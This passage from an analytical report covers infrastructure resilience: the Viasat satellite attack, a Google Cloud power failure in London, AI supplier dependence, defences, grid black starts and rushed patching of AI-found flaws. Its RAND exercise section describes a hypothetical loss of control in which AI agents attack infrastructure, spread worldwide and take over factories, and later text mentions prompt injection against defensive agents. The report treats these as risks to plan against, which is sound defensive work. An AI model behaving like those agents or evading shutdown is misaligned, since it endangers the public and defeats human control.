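The attack on Viasat's satellite network cut a link that part of the power sector relied on. On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine, attackers broke into the system that manages the network's modems and sent commands that overwrote part of the modems' memory. This disabled tens of thousands of modems in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The European Union, Britain and the United States blamed Russia.

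The German manufacturer Enercon used the satellite service to monitor and control wind turbines. It lost contact with about 5,800 of them, with a total capacity of 11,000 MW, although the likely target was Ukraine's communications. The turbines kept generating electricity automatically, as the Polish wind farms did in December 2025. Replacing modems took weeks, and until then a turbine that stopped with a minor fault might have needed a technician's visit.

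A wind turbine can work for weeks without a connection as long as nothing goes wrong with it, but a debit payment usually needs an answer within seconds. Korkali and colleagues called their third version, in which losing communications stops the other system at once, extreme and unrealistic for a power grid, but it describes many card payments fairly well. This may make finance the most exposed of the three sectors to a network failure.

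### The Google Cloud power failure in London

An electrical fault at one site disrupted several British banks on 20 October 2026. Google Cloud (2026) traces the fault to an underground cable that failed at 6:53 a.m. outside a London data centre. The building normally has two main supplies, but staff had disconnected the second for repairs after a generator test six days earlier.

The generators did not start because the sensors for their controllers were on the utility's side of the open switch. The controllers were programmed to start the generators when the supply voltage disappeared, but the sensors still detected voltage on the disconnected supply, so the controllers registered the building as having power. A standby controller did not help because it ran the same program and used the same sensors. Staff tried to transfer the building to a third supply by remote control, but the same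 reading blocked the transfer.

The batteries had about five minutes of power, and the servers went down at 7:00. The third supply was working by 7:54, and power reached the computer halls at 8:20, after an outage of about 80 minutes. Most customers' machines did not recover until 13:08, more than six hours after the servers went down. Engineers spent much of the time after power returned checking storage devices that had stopped abruptly, because restarting services too early could have lost data.

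Google divides its London region into three zones so that customers' services can keep running if one fails. When one did fail, work moved to the other two as intended, but they ran short of capacity. One product also kept three copies of its data and could not run without at least two of them. A scheduling mistake had put two copies in the zone that failed, although the service would have looked properly backed up on a diagram.

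Revolut, a digital bank, had trouble with card payments, cash withdrawals and transfers. Khaleej Times' *UK power outage hits Google Cloud services, disrupts Revolut banking* (2026), an AFP report, cites a source who attributed this to Google. It also reports problems for Lloyds and HSBC customers. According to ITPro's *The Google Cloud outage explained*, the outage also affected the video system for remote court hearings in England and Wales. The reports don't include the number of failed payments, and some banks kept most of their services running.

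The length of a power fault is a poor guide to the length of the outage that follows. A much smaller disturbance had caused a longer outage in the Netherlands in July. Google Cloud (2026) reports that a three-millisecond voltage drop led to a cooling failure and almost 15 hours of trouble for a few specialised services.

### AI providers as a shared supplier

The services Google listed as affected in London included tools for speech recognition and building chatbots. A bank that uses an AI model depends on the company that runs the model, usually on that company's cloud provider, and on the data centre's electricity. Microsoft's outage in November 2026 similarly affected OpenAI and Anthropic by disrupting something they relied on.

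Buying from two AI companies may therefore provide less protection than it seems. In ITPro's report, Scott Dawson of the payments company DECTA asked how many banks know whether their backup supplier uses the same Google infrastructure as their main one. Banks may be unable to answer the same question about their AI suppliers, because a supplier can move its model between data centres without telling customers.

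The effect of an AI outage depends on what the model was doing. A grid operator can use yesterday's demand forecast for several hours and correct it as the day goes on. A fraud filter has to assess each payment within seconds. If it stops, the bank must let payments through unchecked, refuse them, or fall back on simpler rules that it has kept up to date. The last option is the best, but it requires the bank to maintain an old system alongside the new one.

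An AI failure can also overwhelm customer service. Suppose a bank receives 10,000 enquiries an hour, of which AI handles 8,000 and staff handle 2,000. If the AI fails, staff face five times their normal work, probably with extra calls from customers asking what has happened. The bank might once have had enough staff for all 10,000, but the longer the AI works well, the harder it becomes to justify paying for people who would be needed only when it fails.

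Customers who switch to another AI provider can also overload it. If two providers of equal size share a market and half of the first provider's customers move to the second during an outage, the second provider's load rises by 50%. Providers have little spare capacity to absorb such an increase because the chips that run large models are too expensive to leave many idle. The second model may also behave differently from the first, so switching during an emergency is risky for a company that has never tested it.

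Electricity and AI could come to depend on each other. AI data centres need the grid, and they can disturb it by disconnecting at the same time, as they did in Virginia. If grid operators came to need AI that runs in those same data centres, a power fault could disable the software they were using to manage it. No public report describes this circular dependence, and most AI in control rooms still only gives advice. An operator could avoid it by running essential models on its own computers with backup power, or by making sure that staff can manage the grid without them.

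Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, told AFP that the AI boom is making businesses more dependent on a few huge cloud companies. dpa-AFX's *Google Cloud Restores UK Services After Power Outage Disrupts Banks* (2026) reports that British regulators put Google Cloud and several other providers under direct oversight that year, as suppliers critical to finance. After the London failure, the regulators asked Google for more information. Direct oversight did not prevent the outage, but it may help regulators find out which banks' main and backup systems would have gone down together.

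## Containment, manual operation and recovery

Operators can try to break the chain from a first fault to a large outage at any of its links. Most defences act on only one or two links, and each has a cost and a weakness:

| Defence | Link | What it stops | Main cost | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer exposed systems | Access | Attacks on neglected logins and old services | Site visits in place of remote work | Deceived staff, trusted suppliers, forgotten equipment |
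| Narrow permissions | Reach | One stolen login or straying agent changing everything | Waiting for approval | Permissions that pile up over the years |
| Segmentation | Reach and spread | Movement from office to plant | Extra equipment, slower maintenance | Exceptions and shared logins |
| Independent safety limits | Local failure | Dangerous commands, whoever sends them | Needless shutdowns | Wrong settings, or many devices with the same limit |
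| Varied suppliers | Spread | One flaw disabling everything | More training, equipment that works badly together | Hidden shared dependencies |
| Manual operation | Local failure and recovery | Loss of service when software fails | Staff and practice | Too many sites, or work too fast for people |
| Tested restoration | Recovery | Long outages | Rehearsals and spare parts | Damaged equipment, infected backups |

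### Keeping intruders out and confining them

CISA's alert of 30 November on agentic offensive frameworks deals mainly with the early stages of an attack. MeriTalk reports that the agency wants organisations to disconnect systems from the internet where they can, fix the most dangerous flaws first, give users and programs only the access they need, and divide their networks. Staff should also log in with a second proof of identity that a fake website can't collect, such as a physical key that responds only to the real site. Organisations should remove older login methods, because an attacker who can't get past the key will try those instead. Help Net Security adds that CISA advises using these measures together because none is enough alone.

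In 2025, pro-Russian hacktivists often got into operational technology through remote-access tools with default or weak passwords, as Smith (2025) reports in *Pro-Russia Hacktivists Target Global Critical Infrastructure, Agencies Warn*. Their basic methods still interrupted services and forced some operators to switch to manual operation. According to CISA, some attacks also caused physical damage.

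Closing such connections can slow recovery. An engineer who could have reset a pump from home now has to drive to it, and the town may wait an hour longer for water. Closing them also doesn't prevent employees from being deceived, as the Binance engineer was in the fake job interview.

Narrow permissions limit what an intruder can do with a stolen login. The Binance thieves used their stolen token nine days after breaking into the engineer's machine where it was stored. A token that expired after a day would have been useless by then, although thieves who still controlled the machine could have taken its replacement. For AI agents, CISA and its partners advise against broad or unrestricted access, especially to critical systems. But staff who have to request access ten times a day will look for a way around the rule, and a busy manager may give them permanent access to save time.

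Segmentation can confine accidents as well as intruders. Disconnecting two sites was enough to stabilise the FAA's network in November, but by then 17 regional centres were already having problems. A barrier already in place might have confined the flood of messages to Arkansas. Barriers tend to weaken over time because suppliers who need remote access and offices that want live readings get exceptions. After ten years, few people know which exceptions are still in use. The attackers in Poland got from a wind farm to a heat plant through a network that both sites trusted.

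### Safety limits, varied suppliers and manual work

An independent safety limit can work even when an intruder has full control of the software. A boiler's relief valve opens at a set pressure without a computer, so neither an attacker nor a confused AI agent can use software to keep it shut. Electronic safety systems are more flexible, but attackers can reach some of them, as they did at the Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017. Identical limits can also make many devices stop at the same time, as Virginia's data centres did.

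If a network uses routers from several suppliers, a bug in one make leaves the others working, but different makes may work badly together. In KSL's *Cause of FAA systems failure that grounded flights nationwide identified, contractor says*, L3Harris blames incompatible routers for November's halt to flights, though other companies dispute its account. Microsoft has two gateway systems of different designs so that services can move between them if one fails, according to ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage*. Microsoft's November outage followed such a move.

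A backup can also fail along with the main system if both depend on the same data or equipment. In January 2023 the FAA's system for sending safety notices to pilots broke down because someone had damaged a data file. Technicians switched to the backup, but it read the same file, and the FAA stopped departures across the country for about 90 minutes (Fortune, *FAA says computer failure that grounded thousands of flights was caused by*, 2023). In 2025 cuts to two fibre-optic cables disabled both the main and backup data paths for air traffic control around Dallas. CBS News' *Outdated infrastructure is to blame for hours long ground stop* reports that the FAA also blamed L3Harris for not making sure the backups worked. A backup that nobody has tested under realistic conditions deserves much less trust than a system diagram suggests.

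Manual operation restored power in Ukraine in 2015, when crews closed breakers by hand, and kept some British hospitals running on paper during Microsoft's outage. It requires enough people who still know how to do the work. Suppose a water company has 60 pumping stations that each need a visit every eight hours, and a technician can cover four in an eight-hour shift. The company needs 15 technicians per shift, or 45 a day, but it may employ only a dozen if it automated the stations years ago. Some work is also too fast for people, however many are available. Nobody can replace a protective relay that has to act in a fraction of a second, and clerks can't process a large bank's card payments by hand.

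### Restarting a grid without outside power

A black start is difficult because most power stations need electricity before they can produce any. A 500 MW coal station may need about 25 MW for its pumps, fans and controls. Operators therefore begin with the few stations that can start alone:

1. Control rooms find out which equipment still works and open breakers across the dead grid. Otherwise the first power to return would flow into far more homes than it could supply.
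2. A hydroelectric station or small gas turbine starts up, using its own batteries or diesel generator.
3. Operators energise a line from there to a larger power station. A long line with little load pushes voltage up, so they also connect equipment or a few customers to hold it down.
4. The larger station uses this power to start its own machinery, which can take hours.
5. Operators reconnect customers in small blocks and raise generation to match each one.
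6. They join restored areas together once frequency, voltage and the timing of the current's cycles match. Joining two areas out of step can damage generators and black out both.

Operators have to reconnect customers in small blocks because a newly restored area has very little inertia. If its generators hold 1 gigawatt-second of kinetic energy, connecting 20 MW of customers makes frequency fall at 0.5 Hz per second at first. A large grid with 100 gigawatt-seconds would have to lose 2,000 MW of supply for its frequency to fall that fast. Fridges and heaters also tend to switch on together after a long outage, so a district that normally draws 20 MW may briefly draw 40 MW. If operators misjudge the load, generators disconnect and the area loses power again.

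After the 2025 blackout, Spain needed about 16 hours to restore power and Portugal about 12, with nearly all their equipment intact and no attacker to deal with. Recovery could take far longer if equipment were damaged. Crews can often route power around one broken transformer, but replacing a large one can take two years or more, because manufacturers build it to order and it may weigh more than 200 tonnes. If several fail in one area, operators may have to ration electricity there for months. Dragos thinks the attackers who cut power near Kyiv in 2016 intended engineers to damage equipment while restoring it, which would have made the attack much worse.

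Losing communications slows every step of restoring power, because control room operators must know that a line is safe before they energise it, and crews must know when it will go live. Grid companies' own networks and satellite phones help, but batteries at substations often last only about eight hours. After that, staff may have to bring in a generator before they can operate a breaker remotely.

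An intruder who is still in the network can reopen breakers or falsify the readings that operators rely on, so engineers have to check controllers before reconnecting them. If 20 crews had to check 200 substations and each took two hours, the checks alone would take 20 hours. That is longer than the whole recovery took in Spain and long enough for many substation batteries to run down. Crews could start with the substations on the first restoration route, but they would have to operate the rest by hand or leave them off.

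Backups don't fully solve this problem, because an intruder who arrived three months ago may be in every backup made since, and the last clean copy may lack recent settings. Rebuilding a controller can also destroy evidence of how the break-in happened. MeriTalk reports that CISA advises security teams to prepare to collect such evidence quickly. The quick repairs at the small Polish plant kept the heat on, but they could have gone badly if the attackers, who were still in the network, had returned to the same machines.

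Operators can test whether one hydroelectric station starts without power from the grid, but they can't black out a whole country to practise restoring the rest of the system. They practise that with simulators and tabletop exercises, in which people talk through an invented crisis.

### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises

RAND, an American research organisation, ran four exercises of this kind about a national attack by AI agents over two months from spring 2025. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the two-hour sessions, in which participants played senior officials advising the president. Of the 50 participants across all sessions, 17 were current or former government officials, seven of them at the most senior level, and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The mix ranged from 11 officials and no analysts in one session to one official and 11 analysts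 in another.

In the first turn, a huge cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, the participants learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread around the world and begun to take over factories, and their motives are unknown.

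In the first turn, all four groups found that their response depended on who had attacked. They would treat an attack by China as an act of war and prepare for a Chinese move against Taiwan. They would want China in a broad coalition if terrorists were responsible, and would need its help immediately to lock down networks if a rogue AI was. A government can hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation, so participants wanted a much faster way to trace AI attacks. They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have taken over.

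Participants in all four sessions wanted to shut down dangerous or vulnerable systems selectively, but they doubted that the government could do it. They didn't know which systems were most at risk, so they relied on the official list of critical sectors, which includes energy but doesn't identify which substation to disconnect first. The government would also need the cooperation of the companies that make and run the equipment, some of which are abroad. An off switch that works over the network might fail once an attacker controls the device, so some participants wanted physical switches. Others worried that putting shutdown switches in thousands of products could threaten security and civil rights.

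Participants in all four sessions raised the need for backup systems that could replace compromised infrastructure, but only one group raised secure communications. That group pointed out that an AI that had spread so widely would probably have compromised the telephone networks officials needed to coordinate a response. Coming from one group doesn't make the point less valid, since a black start also depends on reliable communications, but RAND's evidence doesn't show that experts in general consider secure communications a priority.

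Role-play by experts can reveal gaps in planning, but it does not measure how likely an event is. RAND chose to focus on a loss of control over AI, and participants had to accept the scenario's premise that the agents spread worldwide. The scenario was set in late 2025 or early 2026. No such attack happened then, but this tells us little either way because RAND did not offer the scenario as a forecast. The participants' uncertainty about what to disconnect would matter just as much in an attack by people.

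### Finding flaws faster than operators can test repairs

AI can reduce the number of ways into a system by finding software flaws before attackers do. In August 2026, American researchers used models from OpenAI and Google to find flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites. Some of the flaws had gone unnoticed for more than ten years, according to Adevărul.

Each newly discovered flaw gives operators more work. Head Topics' *Bank Regulators Probe JPMorgan Chase Outage as AI-Driven Patching Strains Systems* cites a count by the security firm Qualys, in which Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. In the same article, Yuval Itzchakov, co-founder of a company that sells automated attack testing, says that emergency patches go into core systems within hours, often without full testing, and change components that everything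 else depends on.

Most flaws don't justify such a rush. Companies and researchers had disclosed about 100,000 by that point in 2026, and researchers knew of 1,363 that attackers had exploited, or about 1.4%. CISA's advice to fix high-risk flaws first is therefore sensible, but it is hard to predict which flaws attackers will choose. Once a supplier publishes a fix, attackers can study it to find the weakness it repairs, and AI can speed up that work too.

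Operators can roughly calculate how long to delay an update for testing. Suppose an untested update has a 3% chance of causing an outage, and testing cuts that to 0.5%, a reduction of 2.5 percentage points. Suppose also that attackers have a 0.5% chance of breaking in each day until the update is installed. If an outage and a break-in are equally harmful, testing is worth a delay of up to five days (2.5 ÷ 0.5). For a control system behind several barriers, where the daily chance of a break-in is 0.05%, testing is worth a delay of up to 50 days. If a break-in would do ten times as much harm as an outage, these limits fall to half a day and five days.

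These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a single deadline for all updates is a poor rule. A website open to the internet may need a fix the same day, while the controllers at a power station can probably wait for planned maintenance. An operator who needs more time to test an update can block access to the faulty feature or take the service offline until the tests finish.

AI can also help write and run tests, but a model that checks its own repair may overlook the mistakes it made. Testing the repair by a different method, or on a small group of real machines, gives more independent evidence. CrowdStrike released its faulty 2024 update without first trying it on a small group of real machines, though even a staged release can miss a defect like Microsoft's.

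### Did hurried updates cause the November outages?

Several American officials linked the outages of November 2026 to this rush. In Singh's *US tech outages linked to rush to fix AI-detected software vulnerabilities*, which summarises a Financial Times report, Senator Mark Warner says AI is putting companies and agencies under intense pressure to fix flaws immediately, sometimes with several updates at once. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, suspected that multiple patches had caused an outage on an internal National Security Agency (NSA) network.

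Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, attributed the NSA's outage to patches for a PHP flaw that researchers had found with AI, according to Cyprus Mail's *NSA hit by outage as US tech disruptions mount* (2026), a Reuters report. The NSA described a "temporary degradation" during routine maintenance. The accounts are compatible, since installing patches is routine maintenance. Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026) notes that this was the only recent outage that anyone had explicitly and publicly tied to AI.

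The operators' explanations fit the theory to very different degrees:

| Outage | Operator's explanation | Fit with the theory of hurried security fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 12 November | Defect in a fix released from July | Weak: a fix caused it, but an old one |
| FAA, 13 November | Bad installation of a router | Poor: the work replaced an ageing copper line |
| JPMorgan Chase, 16 November | Software bug | Possible: an FBI official blamed a release that day, but its purpose is unknown |
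| Apple, 17 November | Internal update | Possible: its purpose is unknown |
| NSA, 17 November | Routine maintenance | Good: Clayton blamed security patches |

The theory was more plausible when the Financial Times report came out, before Microsoft's final account and the FAA's testimony to Congress. It does not explain the two largest outages. Microsoft's case does show that repairs can cause serious failures, because ITPro reports that the defect came from a fix made specifically for the gateway servers.

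Companies have reasons to avoid admitting they rushed an update, so their explanations aren't conclusive either. Head Topics reports that an employee at a major bank, which it doesn't name, told reporters the bank was hurrying to install recent patches. Cyprus Mail mentions another report that the NSA and Wall Street executives had privately told members of Congress that fixes for AI-discovered flaws had overwhelmed their systems. Reuters could not verify that report. Clayton himself told a House committee that nothing so far indicated that the outages were related.

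Senator Josh Hawley seems to have exaggerated when he said that if this was a coincidence, it was the greatest in the history of the world. After two enormous failures in two days, reporters were looking for more, and a fault at United Airlines that delayed about 150 flights made national news. There is no evidence that staff cuts caused the outages, though they have been suggested as another common cause because Microsoft, the FAA and United had all reduced staff or offered buyouts. Experienced staff do matter once repairs begin.

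### The technology companies' open letter

Some of the pressure to move quickly comes from the technology industry. On 27 August 2026 more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, warned in an open letter that AI-enabled attacks will become far more widespread and sophisticated "in the coming months" (OpenAI, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*). They named hospitals, water treatment plants and the infrastructure of the internet as at risk. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) summarises the letter as a warning that organisations have only months to prepare.

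The letter asks every organisation to fix its highest-risk weaknesses and set higher standards for the software it buys or builds, including code written by AI. It asks security companies to make AI defences that infrastructure operators can use, and governments to share intelligence and provide money. It also asks the leading AI companies to give defenders access to their most capable models during major incidents, along with funding and training.

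These are reasonable requests, and the last would help a small water company that could not afford such a model. But The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic & 100+ Tech Firms Warn Of Narrowing Window* points out that the signatories made no specific commitments and set no deadlines. Many of them also sell the defences they recommend, and some make the models that raise the risk. Meta and xAI did not sign, according to the Israeli news site ynet.

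The prediction has held up fairly well so far, given later warnings from CISA and the FBI. The insurance broker Marsh said its clients reported 105 cyber incidents in the last two weeks of October, compared with 48 in the last two weeks of May. These figures cover only one company's clients and don't show how many of the incidents involved AI.

The defence described in the letter depends on governments to coordinate it. CISA, the American agency responsible for much of that work, has lost more than 1,000 employees since the Trump administration took office, Mother Jones reports, and in the spring the administration proposed cutting its programmes by $700 million. AI tools may make up for some of that, but they can't replace an official who knows whom to call at a power company.

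### When defence has to be automatic

An intruder using an agentic framework can go from first foothold to data theft in minutes, according to Help Net Security, so some defensive decisions will have to be automatic. Other decisions are slow for reasons software can't fix. A draft paper by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group that consulted more than 800 security chiefs, found that the hardest gaps were organisational. Response teams expected one incident at a time, managers had to approve each step, and purchasing departments couldn't adopt a new defence within two to four weeks.

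CISA advises organisations to decide in advance who may act to contain an attack, which requires few resources. If an alert takes ten seconds and the decision takes an hour, a detector ten times faster saves nine seconds, while a duty manager who can authorise action within ten minutes saves 50 minutes. CISA also recommends storing logs separately, where an intruder can't alter them, and setting alerts for bursts of activity, disabled security tools and unusual outgoing traffic. AI is useful for sorting through those logs, and its mistakes do limited harm as long as a person checks the results.

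Automatic action makes most sense when a mistake would be small and easy to reverse. If software wrongly isolates a laptop, one employee loses an hour, but if it wrongly disconnects a grid control room, the operators may be unable to see a cascading failure begin. An attacker could also imitate a break-in to make defensive software shut down an essential server. A defensive agent built on a language model is also open to prompt injection through the emails and log entries it reads.

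If many operators use the same defensive product, one bad update or misjudgement can affect them all at once, as a CrowdStrike update did in 2024. A limit on automatic actions would reduce the damage. Suppose a company with 5,000 computers lets its software isolate only 50 in ten minutes without approval. A faulty rule could then disconnect only 50 machines before someone has to decide whether to continue, and the software could still contain a real intrusion on ten machines. The limit would be too low for a worm that infects 500 machines in those ten minutes, so the company needs a manager who can raise it at any hour.

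In a plant, the safest automatic response may be to cut the connections to the office network and the internet while the machinery keeps running. This stops an outside attacker from sending further commands. It works only if the plant can run without those connections, which CISA has been urging operators to prepare for since May. If an operator has never tried running that way, disconnecting over a false alarm could cause an outage.
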